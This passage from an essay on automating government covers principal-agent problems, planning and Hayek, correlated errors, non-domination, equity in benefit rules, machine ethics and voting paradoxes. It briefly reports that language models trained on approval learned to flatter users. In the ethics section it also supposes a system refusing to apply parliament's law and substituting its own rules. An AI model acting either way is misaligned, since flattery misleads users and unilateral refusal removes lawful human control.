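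Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) applies principal-agent theory to AI systems in government and concludes that the theory's six core assumptions still hold. For example, the machine's work affects the principal, who cannot observe it directly. Unlike a human agent, the machine optimises within limits that people set during its development. If those limits serve someone's private interest, so will the machine's work, even if the machine has no interests of its own. Outside suppliers and standardised tools further reduce the principal's control.

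Automation therefore removes one part of the problem, because a housing officer can no longer favour a cousin or avoid the difficult files. The rest moves to whoever chooses the objective, the data and the supplier, where the stakes are higher. To corrupt a housing service with a thousand officers, someone would have to bribe many of them and hope they all kept quiet. In an automated service, altering a single weight could have the same effect. Lobbying would also move, as the landlords in the example would stop courting officials and hire economists to argue for a different measure of local rents, in a technical consultation that few tenants would read.

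Suppliers also have interests, above all in keeping the contract. MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called the growing British presence of Palantir, an American data company, an unacceptable point of weakness, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Vendor lock-in on public sector data is an "unacceptable point of weakness"* (2026). They urged the government to use a 2027 break clause in the company's contract for a health service data platform. The National Audit Office describes an imbalance between technology companies and the officials who deal with them, and advises government to employ someone who can "cut through the 'hype'". This is an old principal-agent problem, because the supplier (the agent) knows more than the government (the principal) about what the government is buying.

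The best reply is that the problem may be smaller once it moves from officials to programs. Outsiders can test a program on a million invented tenants, changing one detail at a time to see how the grant changes, which they cannot do with an official. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that AI need not be opaque, and that when nobody can be held to account for a system, the cause is how people designed it. If that is right, a state could demand published objectives, open access for testing and contracts it can leave. Public choice theory gives some reason to doubt that it would, because ministers who benefit from a program's settings have little incentive to let critics examine them, so the law would have to require outside scrutiny.

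Better machinery could also make misuse more effective, because slowness and incompetence limit the damage a corrupt ministry can do. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) start from the idea that free societies survive in a "narrow corridor" between a state too strong for its citizens and one too weak to govern. They argue that very capable AI could push a country out of this corridor on either side, by strengthening state surveillance or by making private actors more powerful than the state.

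All this assumes that the machine has no interests. Hughes (2018), in *Algorithms and Posthuman Governance*, thinks that an AI sovereign would probably have interests contrary to those of the people it governed, and therefore prefers machinery with no consciousness or will of its own. If Hughes is right, the machine would be one more self-interested agent in the chain, and probably a very able one.

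### What a planner can know

Bounded rationality, an idea from the American political scientist and economist Herbert Simon, means that people make decisions with limited information, time and ability to calculate. They therefore "satisfice", searching only until they find an option that is good enough. A ministry revising rent support might compare only four proposals because its staff don't have time for more. Sætra's case for machine policymaking relies on the claim that AI is better than people at large problems with a lot of data and uncertain long-term effects.

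Machines push these limits back a long way but do not remove them. If a housing law contains 40 yes-or-no choices, it has about 1.1 trillion possible versions. A computer that scored a million versions per second would need 13 days to try them all. With 60 choices, it would need more than 36,000 years. Clever search methods avoid trying every version, but they usually give up the guarantee of finding the best one, so the machine satisfices too. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) makes the general point that if the best arrangement for a society would take too long to compute, its efficiency is irrelevant in practice. "Optimal" in the case for machine government should therefore usually be read as "better than what we had", though this is no reason to prefer the ministry's four proposals.

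A deeper objection is that the planner lacks the facts, however fast it calculates. It comes from the socialist calculation debate, which the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises opened in 1920, about whether a state could run an economy without markets. Suppose a planner can build a bridge from steel or concrete. In a market economy, prices show which option uses up more of what other people want. Mises argued that if the state owned all the steelworks and cement plants, nobody would trade them, so they would have no market prices and the planner could not compare the two bridges sensibly.

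The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied that a planning board could set prices itself. The board would raise the price of steel when it ran short and lower it when it piled up. By trial and error, the board could find the same prices as a market. Lange's reply treats the economy as an enormous calculation whose inputs are already available, so it appeals to people who think a large computer could do the calculation.

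In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), Friedrich Hayek argued that no one has all the knowledge an economy needs, because it is scattered among millions of people. As *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) reconstructs his argument, this knowledge is also tied to particular situations and often out of date before a central authority could collect and use it. Some of it is tacit, meaning that people act on it but could not write it down. For example, a builder may know by the look of a wall that a flat will be damp in January. Prices let others use such knowledge without having it. In Hayek's example, if a tin mine closes or a new use for tin appears, the price rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less tin without needing to know why.

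Modern computing has changed part of this debate. Hughes recounts that Soviet planners had few computers, took years to collect the data for a single plan, and received factory reports that were widely known to be useless. Since the 1990s, the computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell have argued that better computers and telecommunications could solve the calculation problem. Hughes cites Walmart, the American retailer, as a planned economy that already works. He says it has more than 11,000 stores and about $32 billion in inventory, forecasts demand from live sales data, and reorders goods automatically.

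Walmart is good evidence that large-scale planning is possible, but it is a weak reply to Mises and Hayek, because it buys from suppliers at market prices and loses customers if it plans badly. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020) defends planning in physical quantities, such as kilos of rice. It reports that even opponents of planning now accept that computation should not be an obstacle, but it concedes that the argument about knowledge is "still very valid", because the planner would not know what to compute.

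Preferences are the hardest case, because people often discover what they want only when they have to choose. A tenant may tell a survey that a second bedroom matters most, then take a smaller flat near a sister after seeing what each would cost. Until then, the tenant had no settled preference for a planner to collect. An AI system could learn from rents, searches and past moves, and interview every tenant at length, which Lange's board could never have done. But if it then assigned the flats itself, tenants would stop making the choices it had learned from, and its data would gradually become outdated. Tenants would also have reason to exaggerate in the interviews, because they could ask for a second bedroom without giving up something else, as they would have to if they were paying for it.

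Recent research has not settled the matter. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) compares planning from one centre with planning from several, but its model fixes in advance how much of each input every product needs. By its own account, the experiment does not yet give the planners a common problem of discovery, which was Hayek's main concern. *A Formalization of Austrian Economics* (2026) expresses Mises's question in formal logic, as whether any allocation of an economy's resources would achieve a given policy objective. It covers only human policymakers with the limits that Mises and Hayek described, so its theorems do not directly establish what a machine could do. A real machine would still have finite data and computing power, and in that respect it would be more like a ministry than an all-knowing planner.

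Hayek's argument is strongest against a government that replaces markets, and a liberal democracy could automate its ministries while leaving its markets alone. If a machine pays rent support in cash, the tenant still chooses the flat and the landlord still sets the rent. The AI Economist similarly set taxes and left its simulated workers to decide what to do. But a machine that allocates the flats needs all the knowledge that Hayek thought it could not have. The argument doesn't favour ministers over machines either, because a minister in the capital knows even less about the damp flat. The economists Bowles, Kirman and Sethi, whom *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* cites, read Hayek's market as an algorithm that works well only with the right institutions, competition and type of knowledge.

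The argument does count against centralisation inside government. A housing officer who has worked in one town for ten years knows which landlords inflate their rents and which employers pay late, and little of this is in any database. A national system would lose that knowledge unless somebody found a way to record it. This danger grows if early success with cash grants persuades ministers that the machine can also decide where everyone should live.

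### When errors arrive together

Spreading decisions among many people also spreads their mistakes. Suppose officials make a million decisions a year and get 5 per cent wrong, each independently of the others. That produces about 50,000 mistakes, and because so many separate errors even out, nearly every year's total would fall between 49,300 and 50,700. A machine that gets 2 per cent wrong makes 20,000 mistakes. Now suppose that there is also a 1 per cent chance each year of a fault that makes half of all decisions wrong. The expected number of mistakes per year is

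0.99 × 20,000 + 0.01 × 500,000 = 24,800

On average, the machine makes about half as many mistakes as the officials. It would still average fewer as long as the yearly chance of the fault stayed below 6.25 per cent. Almost every year would have about 20,000 mistakes, and a rare one would have 500,000, ten times as many as the officials ever make, so no actual year would be close to the average of about 24,800. Over thirty years, the chance of at least one year with 500,000 mistakes is 26 per cent.

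The average hides this because it counts the 500,000th mistake as no worse than the first. Later mistakes do more harm because people wait longer for their appeals to be heard. If tribunals can hear 60,000 cases a year, they can cope with every mistake the officials make. After the bad year they would need more than eight years to hear everyone, and a tenant facing eviction cannot wait that long. Shelters and advice centres would be full for the same reason. A real example of this kind of error is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used one flawed method to calculate the debts of hundreds of thousands of people.

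Official methods can lead to the same mistake. The UK government's framework values a reduction in errors by multiplying the fall in the average number of errors by the average cost of one. At £100 per error, the machine would save (50,000 − 24,800) × £100, or £2.52 million a year. In the bad year it would cost an extra £45 million, even if the cost per error stayed the same. The framework warns that automation may increase wrong decisions, and it recommends testing worst cases. But its examples of what to test are how many people adopt a system and how much time it saves, so an analyst could follow them without considering a shared fault.

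The example is unfair to machines in two respects. Officials' errors are not really independent, because a misleading circular or a common prejudice can affect a whole department. And in the example's bad year, nobody repairs the fault for twelve months. If the decisions are spread evenly and someone stops the fault within about 23 days, even the faulty year has fewer mistakes than the officials make. Someone would probably notice a fault that spoiled half of all decisions well before then, but one that affected only tenants with irregular incomes, who may be less likely to complain, could last for years. The speed of detection therefore matters as much as the error rate, and a ministry that dismissed all its caseworkers would have fewer people likely to notice a fault.

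A government could also divide cases among several systems. Suppose four separately built systems each handle a quarter, and each has its own 1 per cent chance of the fault.

| Who decides | Ordinary year | Year with a fault | Yearly average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | 50,000 | n/a | 50,000 |
| One machine | 20,000 | 500,000 | 24,800 |
| Four separate machines | 20,000 | 140,000 | 24,800 |

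Years with a fault would be more common, at almost 4 per cent instead of 1, but a typical one would bring much less harm. Four systems would cost more to build and check, and two tenants with identical files might receive different answers. The benefit would also depend on the systems being separate, because one fault could still affect every case if all four ran on the same supplier's model.

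## The liberal case: equal treatment and freedom from officials' discretion

Many liberals would object if two tenants with identical files received different decisions, because a tenant's home would then depend on who or what handled the file. They therefore have a reason to welcome automation even if it saves no money. A person who lives under fixed rules is also freer than one who depends on an official's goodwill, and a machine's decisions do not depend on goodwill.

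The philosophers Sparks and Jayaram (2022) develop this argument in detail in *Rule by Automation*. They use the title phrase for any automated process that replaces human discretion in administering, enforcing or adjudicating the law, from a camera that issues traffic tickets to software that decides on parole. This is narrower than fully automated government, because people still make the laws.

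### Freedom as non-domination

The argument starts from neo-republicanism, a theory of freedom unrelated to the American party. The philosopher Philip Pettit and other neo-republicans hold that people can be unfree even when nobody interferes with them, contrary to the more familiar view. Their example is a slave whose kindly master never interferes. The slave can do as he likes, but only while the master allows it. They call this domination, and define a dominator as an agent who can intentionally and arbitrarily interfere with someone's choices. "Arbitrarily" means at least that nothing controls the power. Pettit's "eyeball test" is that free people can look each other in the eye without fear or deference. A tenant who takes care to charm the housing officer fails it, even if the officer is kind and the rent support arrives.

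Law is the usual limit on officials' power over tenants. An officer bound by law may not refuse a tenant out of dislike. But an officer must still decide whether a month in hospital is a "good reason" for a late application, and when the law allows either answer, the tenant depends on that officer's will. Sparks and Jayaram argue that automated rules remove more of this power because software has no will to impose, gives answers that do not change from one officer to the next, and cannot punish a tenant for showing too little respect.

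Pettit argues that officials can have discretion without dominating anyone. He thinks discretion is harmless if people can contest decisions, if the official deserves trust by local standards, if citizens have equal influence over the laws that bind the official, and if those laws rest on reasons everyone can accept. Someone who is refused under these conditions has, in his view, just had "tough luck". Sparks and Jayaram offer police searches as a counterexample. In the United States an officer may stop and search someone on "reasonable suspicion", and because the phrase is vague, the authorities often defer to the officer's judgement. All Pettit's conditions could hold, and the person being searched would still be at the officer's mercy. The example is a good one, though courts could solve much of the problem without software if they stopped deferring to the police.

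### Equality between citizens and officials

Some neo-republicans think people can be dominated without anyone dominating them. A caste system, for example, degrades people through the standing it gives them, whether or not anyone exercises power over them. If they are right, removing officials' discretion achieves less than it seemed to. Sparks and Jayaram therefore add a second argument, from relational equality. On this view, equality is mainly about how people stand towards one another, and a society is unequal if some people rank above others, however it divides its money.

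Officials threaten this kind of equality because they have power that other citizens lack. The legal theorist Paul Gowder argues that the rule of law makes their power acceptable by requiring them to follow existing rules in good faith (regularity), explain how the rules apply and hear the other side (publicity), and draw no irrelevant distinctions between people (generality). Software never acts in bad faith, and its designers can restrict it to a list of acceptable factors. Sparks and Jayaram also draw on the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who sees an advantage in inherited laws because the dead cannot be anyone's social superiors. They add that an automated system cannot be anyone's social superior either.

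This argument is stronger on regularity and generality than on publicity. A program that applies a written rule can show the tenant which line led to the refusal, but a system that has learned its rule from examples may not be able to. Bell (2021), in *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?*, sees the same trade-off in American agencies, where AI could reduce the inconsistency caused by low-level officials' discretion but is itself opaque.

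### A relationship with those in power

Sparks and Jayaram admit some doubt about their own conclusion. They suspect that anyone who imagines being sent to prison by a machine will feel uneasy, even if the sentence is perfectly just, and they look for a reason why.

One possible reason to prefer human judges is that a judge could end up on trial and a machine could not. But judges rarely do, and the mere possibility of swapping places seems too weak a reason. A society that picked its lifetime rulers by lottery in childhood would not be democratic, even though anyone might have been chosen. A better explanation may be that citizens can judge human officials in return. A tenant can resent the housing officer who refused them, and the officer, being human, can feel that resentment. In a caste system, by contrast, the lower castes have no standing to blame the upper. So people may value a relationship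 with those who hold power over them as well as protection from that power.

A tenant can criticise a program but cannot sensibly resent it. They could blame its designer, who may reply, sometimes truthfully, that nobody could have foreseen the case. Sparks and Jayaram are unsure how much is lost, since "society, after all, isn't like a marriage". The answer probably varies between services. A tenant who gets a standard letter from an office they have never visited has little relationship to lose, while a defendant facing a judge has much more. A machine with something like a will of its own might be an appropriate target for blame, but it could also dominate people, and the original argument for using it would fail.

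### Whoever writes the rules

Once software replaces the housing officer, the tenant may simply depend on whoever configured it. Sparks and Jayaram have two replies. First, even a self-serving rule is better than its author's whims, because people know where they stand and need not curry favour. Second, under the right conditions the software would not carry out its makers' private will. They contrast a bank's loan algorithm, which serves bankers whom the customers did not choose, with a public system that citizens' representatives adopt, that people can contest, and that considers only factors everyone can accept. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, argues that advertising and social media algorithms already dominate their users, but finds this compatible with Sparks and Jayaram's position. On both accounts, the test is whether people can hold the makers to account.

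The first reply works only if the rules are public and reasonably stable. The French family benefits program, with the law printed beside the code, would qualify. A formula that the ministry revised every month would not, nor would one with so many variables that it singled out forty particular households.

Software can also make rules that nobody announced. Tech Policy Press' *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* discusses eCAT, a tool for examiners of American disability claims. If the tool does not offer a line of reasoning, that reasoning never reaches the record a court reviews. The judge cannot tell that the software's design, rather than the examiner's judgement, left it out.

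The second reply limits the whole argument. Because it keeps elected representatives in charge of the machine, it supports automating the administration of the law but not letting machines form policy.

### Cases the rule does not fit

Equal treatment also requires treating different cases differently. A rule that rejects every late application treats a tenant who was in a coma the same as one who forgot. Aristotle called it equity to correct a general law in a case its makers did not foresee. Mercy, by contrast, spares people something they could justly have suffered. A neo-republican has reason to be wary of mercy, since anyone who must ask for it depends on another person's will. Equity is harder to give up, because the tenant who was in a coma has a just claim to an exception.

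*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) shows how equal treatment and equity can conflict. Posner and Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a case that earlier researchers had put to 61 American federal judges. A woman had suffered terrible injuries in a car accident, and the court had to apply the law of either Nebraska, whose law would allow her $750,000 for pain and similar losses, or Kansas, which capped such damages at $250,000. GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs, while the judges did so 52 per cent of the time.

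When the judges departed from the law, however, they tended to do so by not applying the cap. The law required it in 46 per cent of their cases, and they applied it in 31 per cent. The shortfall was 17 percentage points where the law was a broad standard and 8 where it was a precise rule. Posner and Saran suggest that the judges may have been trying to do justice to a badly injured woman. They also doubt that the standard had only one correct answer, so the 52 per cent figure may be unfair to the judges. Making one party more likeable had no significant effect on the judges or on GPT-5. In *Judge AI* (2026), the same researchers' earlier study of a war crimes case, factors outside the law did influence judges but had little effect on GPT.

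Newer models are not always so rigid. In *JusticeAxis*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had lawyers write three judgments for each of 256 real criminal cases: the one the court reached, one that applied the statute regardless of circumstances, and one that relied on unsupported grounds. On the 128 cases used for testing, GPT-5.6's outcome was closest to the court's in 120, to the rigid judgment in seven and to the unsupported judgment in one. The three open-weight models erred more often, usually toward the unsupported judgment. Because the benchmark treats the court's decision as correct, it cannot show whether the court or the model was merciful enough. But it weakens the claim that a machine can only apply rules mechanically.

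Legislatures sometimes give officials discretion because they want them to use judgement. McCann (2023), in *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State*, warns that algorithms can restrict this discretion. According to *Combatting the Code book forum* (2025), a discussion on the Australian public law blog AUSPUBLAW, an official who always defers to the software may be acting unlawfully, despite having the formal power to override it.

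### Equal rules, unequal data

A system trained on past decisions can also reproduce officials' prejudices, even when it removes their discretion. Suppose officers accepted 80 per cent of late applications from fluent writers but only 60 per cent from people who wrote poorly and had equally good reasons for being late. A system trained to imitate them would consistently, and without ill will, reject 200 more of every 1,000 late applications from people who wrote poorly than from fluent writers.

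Records can also mislead in less obvious ways. News From The States reports that when Indiana reduced its Medicaid rolls, far more people lost coverage because the state had not received their paperwork by a deadline than because they were ineligible, and that thousands later returned. A system that treated every closed case as an ineligible person would learn to classify people who miss their mail as likely to be ineligible.

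Asking everyone the same questions can produce unequal treatment even without biased data. Some British tenants qualify for a higher rate of help with their rent. According to Ekklesia, a British think tank, the online claim form did not ask whether applicants met the conditions for that rate, so people entitled to more support lost out.

### A late claim from hospital

Universal credit, Britain's main means-tested benefit, has a rule for people who claim late, such as a tenant in hospital. The ministry must backdate the claim by up to a month if one of several listed circumstances applies, such as illness, disability or a failure of the ministry's computer system, and if the claimant therefore "could not reasonably have been expected" to claim earlier. Three Upper Tribunal judges examined the rule in *AM v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2022).

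Under strict rules, a program would need only the list. The tenant enters the dates of a three-week hospital stay, the hospital confirms them, and the tenant receives three weeks' money without having to plead. This easily passes the eyeball test. But a tenant with a broken ankle who could have claimed from bed on a laptop gets the same three weeks, while someone who spent that time beside a dying parent gets nothing because the list does not cover it.

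Strict procedure has already failed a tenant like this one. *Too late for a backdate?*, an article by Mears and Williams for the Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), a British charity, describes a claimant who missed three weeks of universal credit while in hospital. The ministry did not dispute the hospital stay but refused to backdate the claim because the claimant had asked only after the first month. The online form had no question about an earlier start date. Lower tribunals disagreed about the law until the Upper Tribunal ruled for claimants in 2022. The Court of Appeal upheld that decision in March 2024 and strongly criticised the form, according to CPAG's *No requirement to request backdating before a claim to universal credit determined*.

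The word "reasonably" leaves room for human judgement. An official can ask how ill the tenant was, whether they had a phone, and whether anyone could have helped. Another official might weigh the same answers differently, and correcting a mistake can take years. In *CU v The Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2024), a dispute over one month's benefit, an Upper Tribunal judge found that a lower tribunal had not fully considered the circumstances of a man whose disability had delayed his claim. The lower tribunal reheard the case and dismissed it again, and the Upper Tribunal was deciding a second appeal in January 2026.

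A system able to weigh reasons could ask every claimant the missing question, read the hospital's letter, follow up on anything unclear and give written reasons within minutes. It could distinguish the coma from the broken ankle. If parliament replaced the list with a general test of good reason, it could help the grieving child too. But the tenant would find its answers harder to predict than a list's, so it would lack part of what Sparks and Jayaram valued in automation. Someone would also have to tell it what "reasonably" means, and a slightly stricter wording could cost thousands of people a month's rent.

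Such a system still seems the best of the three for granting claims, because few people need protection from a correct payment. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) accepts automated decisions in simple cases with low stakes, such as a fishing licence, if people can appeal to a person reasonably soon and nearby. But a refusal could cost someone just out of hospital a month's rent, which is not a low stake. A ministry could let the system approve late claims on its own and send proposed refusals to an official, who would have to give reasons.

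### How far power reaches, and who holds it

So far the liberal argument has left democracy in place. Hayek offers a way to question it, though his argument about scattered knowledge makes him an unlikely ally of government by computer. In *Principles of a Liberal Social Order*, he distinguishes liberalism, which concerns the extent of government's power, from democracy, which concerns who holds it. The opposite of liberalism is totalitarianism, and that of democracy is authoritarianism. A majority could vote to control every part of life, while an unelected ruler might leave people largely alone.

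A liberal who accepts this distinction can at least consider an unelected machine government. If a constitution confined it to a few tasks and it kept to general rules, its citizens might be freer from interference than people under an ambitious elected majority. Hayek valued democracy as a means, not in itself. According to *What, if anything, is wrong with Hayek's model constitution?* (2015), he shared the view that it was the only peaceful way to remove bad rulers. People would therefore need another peaceful way to remove a machine government, and it is hard to think of one that does not involve voting.

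The neo-republican argument also counts against an unelected government of this kind. If nobody can make it respect its limits, its citizens are in the position of the slave with the kindly master, at least if the machine, or someone behind it, has a will of its own. Non-domination and Hayek's distinction can both lead a liberal towards automation, but they differ on whether citizens must control the result. Bellamy (1994), in *'Dethroning Politics'*, adds that the usual arguments for democracy are themselves liberal, such as the need for individuals' consent and the value of open disagreement in finding the truth. A liberal democracy that kept only its liberal half would become a different kind of state, and whether that state had the right to rule is a further question.

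### Can a system that optimises be neutral?

Many liberals also want the state to be neutral between ways of life. In the version associated with the American philosopher John Rawls, the state must justify its use of power in terms that all reasonable citizens can accept, whatever they think makes a life good (Place, 2025, *Can Political Liberals Have a Coherent Position on AI and Work?*). Perfectionists, by contrast, hold that some ways of living are better than others, and many of them would let the state promote the better ones.

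A machine has no religion or social class to bias it, but it needs an objective, and an objective ranks outcomes in a way that can favour one way of life over another. Suppose it has £10 million for families with young children and can either fund nursery places or give every family the same amount of cash. Nurseries will probably score higher if the objective is hours of paid work, and cash if it is time that parents spend with their children. Neither objective is neutral between a parent who wants a career and one who wants to stay at home. The AI Economist's formula, productivity multiplied by equality, has a similar slant, because a well-paid worker who gives up income to paint or pray lowers productivity, and the formula doesn't count the value of the painting or the prayer.

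Even if a machine aims to satisfy people's own preferences, someone must still decide whether it should count a majority's preference about how a minority should live. The machine also can't safely pursue a liberal value such as autonomy. Place cites a delivery rider who admits that the work is technically dull but loves the changing city and the people. Some critics call such riders' sense of autonomy an illusion. Place argues that if the state banned the job for that reason, it would impose one contested idea of autonomy on people who reject it. A machine told to maximise autonomy as the critics define it might well do the same.

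The best reply is that neutrality depends on how a policy is justified, not on its effects, since every tax and school timetable suits some lives better than others. Rawls thought all citizens have an interest in being able to form, revise and pursue their own idea of a good life, and to cooperate fairly with people who have different ones. A secure home and a minimum income help with this whatever someone's plans are, so a machine that guaranteed them could be neutral in the relevant sense.

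This works for a minimum but not for a machine that must keep increasing something. Once everyone has enough, a further rise in income or employment matters more in some ways of life than in others. Parliaments face the same problem, but they run out of time and leave many things alone. A machine programmed to raise employment might detect that a weekly day of worship lowers it and begin scheduling compulsory job interviews on that day, though nobody had meant to burden a religion. A liberal would do better to give the machine a minimum to secure and a list of matters it may not touch, and to leave the rest to parliament.

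## Whether the systems could be ethical enough to govern

The case for machine government assumes that the systems would be ethical as well as competent. Calling a machine "ethical" could mean that it follows moral rules, that it predicts what people would approve of, or that it understands moral reasons and acts on them. Engineers have built machines of the first two kinds, at least in simple forms. Philosophers disagree about whether the third kind is possible, although it is probably what most people imagine when they hear the proposal.

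### Following moral rules

The oldest method is to write the rules down and check the machine's plans against them. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) describes programs called governors, which block any plan that would break a rule. In a housing service, a governor might block every eviction of a family with a newborn, even if the rest of the system recommended it. Engineers can also use a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings to check in advance that the system will always choose the plan that breaks the fewest rules.

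In one experiment that Nallur describes, researchers gave a humanoid robot the three laws from Isaac Asimov's science fiction: do not harm people, obey them, and protect yourself, in that order of priority. Every few seconds, a program predicted what the robot's next action would do. It scored any predicted breach of a law as a loss, with the largest loss for harm to a person, and changed the robot's goals if the prediction was bad. Nallur points out that a single typing error in the scores could have reversed the robot's priorities.

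Rules also fail when they conflict or when their authors did not foresee a case. The housing service might also have a rule that no landlord may go unpaid for more than three months, and a family with a newborn might fall four months behind. Other rules depend on things that are hard to measure. The laws of war forbid harm out of proportion to the military gain, and Nallur knew of no governor that could judge this. A language model would now give an answer, but the system would then rely on the model's judgement instead of a fixed rule. Public law has many terms that are similarly hard to measure, such as "reasonable" and "fair".

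Mathematics also limits how reliably a machine can make ethical decisions. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, imagine an engineer with a criminal past who delivers the software for a railway switch, along with its full source code. A robot must release her if the software is safe and detain her if it could ever send a train into a group of workers. No program can get every case of this kind right, even though one choice is clearly right and the code contains all the information needed to make it.

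The proof relies on the halting problem, which is that no program can always tell whether another program will eventually stop. If a perfect checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, running for ever if the prediction is that it will stop and stopping otherwise. The checker would be wrong either way, so it cannot exist. Suppose the switch endangers the workers only after some other calculation has finished. The switch is then safe only if that calculation never finishes, so a robot that could always tell whether the switch was safe could also solve the halting problem.

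Englert and colleagues accept that the case is artificial, and they do not claim that a human guard would do better. A ministry can avoid much of the difficulty by using only programs simple enough to check, as most benefit formulas are. But if it let AI systems write software without restriction, it could not count on another program to certify all of it.

### Predicting approval

A machine can also learn from people's judgements. Nallur describes an early medical advice program that worked out general rules from training cases and was meant to find rules that medical ethicists would accept. If a patient refused an antibiotic that might save their life, the program advised the nurse to try again to change the patient's mind. Developers of language models do something similar on a far larger scale. They ask people which of two answers is better, train a second model to predict these preferences,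 and adjust the language model until its answers score well. This works better in unfamiliar cases, because nobody has to write a rule for each one.

People can approve of things that are wrong, so even a system that perfectly predicts public approval can make wrong decisions. If 70 per cent of the public would refuse emergency housing to anyone just out of prison, a system that followed majority approval would refuse it to all of them.

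People also judge only what they can see. They may prefer a report that omits a problem to one that mentions it, and language models trained on approval have learned to flatter their users. The system, too, is limited to what it observes. Nallur notes that when a machine learns from rewards, its designer must make sure it can learn ethical behaviour from those observations. A housing system that never receives data on what happens to the tenants it refuses cannot learn that some of them became homeless.

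### Acting on moral reasons

A machine that acted on moral reasons would spare the family with the newborn because eviction would harm the child. It would also recognize that much the same reason applied to a tenant having chemotherapy, even if no rule or survey covered the case. Nobody knows how to build such a machine reliably. Developers come closest by training models on written principles and examples of careful reasoning, in the hope that the models will apply them sensibly elsewhere. Anthropic, for example, publishes a "constitution" for its Claude models.

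Many philosophers would want more than good answers from a machine. Spiegel (2024) explains in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* that computer scientists call something an agent if it takes in information and acts on its surroundings, while philosophers usually require it to have deliberated about goals of its own. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that a thing can have purposes without being a moral agent. This is true of infants and many animals, and perhaps of some software. Spiegel doubts that the boundary between machines and moral agents is as sharp as philosophers tend to assume.

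A government could leave that debate open and test whether a system's decisions respond to the right reasons. The decision should probably change if the tenant who applied late was on holiday instead of in a coma, but it should not change if only the tenant's name is different. Recent language models can do well on such tests, but a system might pass by imitating people who act on moral reasons, and the imitation could fail in a case unlike anything in the system's training.

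A system that could really reason morally would create a different problem, because it might conclude that parliament's housing law was unjust and refuse to apply it. Many people would admire an official who refused, but they would expect the official to resign or object openly, not to keep paying tenants under rules the official had made up.

How much ethical ability a system needs depends on the work it does. A program that pays a fixed grant to everyone below a certain income only has to follow rules. A system that judges excuses for late applications needs some grasp of reasons, or a very good imitation of it.

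### Ethical by whose standard?

Even a machine that acted on moral reasons would need to give some reasons more weight than others, and citizens disagree about the weights. Spiegel gives the example of a rescue robot that can reach either a group of five people or one person on their own. If the aim is to save the most lives, it should go to the five. If everyone has a right to an equal chance of rescue, it should toss a coin, which gives each of the six a 50 per cent chance but saves three people on average instead of five. Thoughtful people defend both policies, so engineers told to make the robot "be ethical" would not know which one to build in.

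HERA, a project that Nallur describes, represents several ethical theories as logical formulas and checks an action against each. Such a system could usefully show a minister where the theories disagree, but the minister would still have to choose between them.

This ambiguity matters less in some parts of government than in others. Almost everyone agrees that a housing system should not deliberately lose files or favour a minister's relatives. People disagree mostly about policy, such as whether a scarce flat should go to the family in most danger or the one that has waited longest.

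### Three ways to choose

The simplest way to choose a standard is to let an authority decide. Parliament could rank the aims of housing policy, or a court could say which rights the machine must never infringe. This produces a clear answer, and people know whom to blame. But someone would still have to turn parliament's general terms into instructions for the machine. With commercial models, a developer no voter chose has already done much of that work.

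A second way is to collect people's preferences and combine them. In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee and colleagues did this with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers carry surplus food from donors to organisations that can use it. Sending food to the nearest organisation saves time, but a poorer neighbourhood further away may need it more. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff each helped build a model of their own judgement, mainly by repeatedly choosing between two possible recipients that differed in distance, poverty and other factors. For each delivery, every person's model ranked the recipients, and the system combined the rankings.

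Participants felt that the models represented their beliefs, and the researchers found that the resulting algorithm distributed food more fairly. But when the researchers asked participants how much say each group should have, the staff received the largest share. A state that copied the method would first have to decide whether tenants, landlords and taxpayers should have an equal say.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) was a later and larger exercise. The company asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to contentious questions, compared their rankings with its written rules for its models, and changed some of the rules. OpenAI decided which changes to make, so the participants were advising an authority, whereas the Pittsburgh participants' models helped to produce the decisions.

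The third way is for citizens to deliberate, hearing evidence and arguing with one another before they decide. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, a group of 99 members of the public and a chair, discussed abortion over several weekends in 2016 and 2017 and recommended changing the constitution. Voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum. A similar assembly could consider who should get scarce flats. Its members would have time to change their minds, which a survey rarely allows, but there would be few of them, and whoever chose the experts and wrote the agenda would have some influence over the result. An assembly that failed to agree would still have to vote.

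### What voting cannot do

Combining preferences has limits that no computer can remove. Suppose three voters are choosing whether to allocate emergency flats by need, by time in the queue or by lottery.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Need | Queue | Lottery |
| 2 | Queue | Lottery | Need |
| 3 | Lottery | Need | Queue |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer need to the queue, voters 1 and 2 prefer the queue to a lottery, and voters 2 and 3 prefer a lottery to need. Whichever rule wins, a majority would rather have another, which is called a Condorcet cycle. If the voters hold two rounds, the order decides the outcome. If they start with need against the queue, need wins the first round and then loses to the lottery. If they start with the queue against the lottery, the queue wins the first round and then loses to need.

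Lee and colleagues combined rankings with the Borda count, which gives points for each position. With three options, a first choice gets two points, a second choice one and a third choice none. In the example all three rules get three points, so the method produces a tie. It can also give odd results without a cycle. Suppose three voters rank need first, then the queue, then the lottery, and two voters rank the queue first, then the lottery, then need. The queue wins with seven points, against six for need and two for the lottery. Without the lottery, need beats the queue by three votes to two. The person who draws up the list therefore has considerable power, because including an option that nobody ranked first can change the winner.

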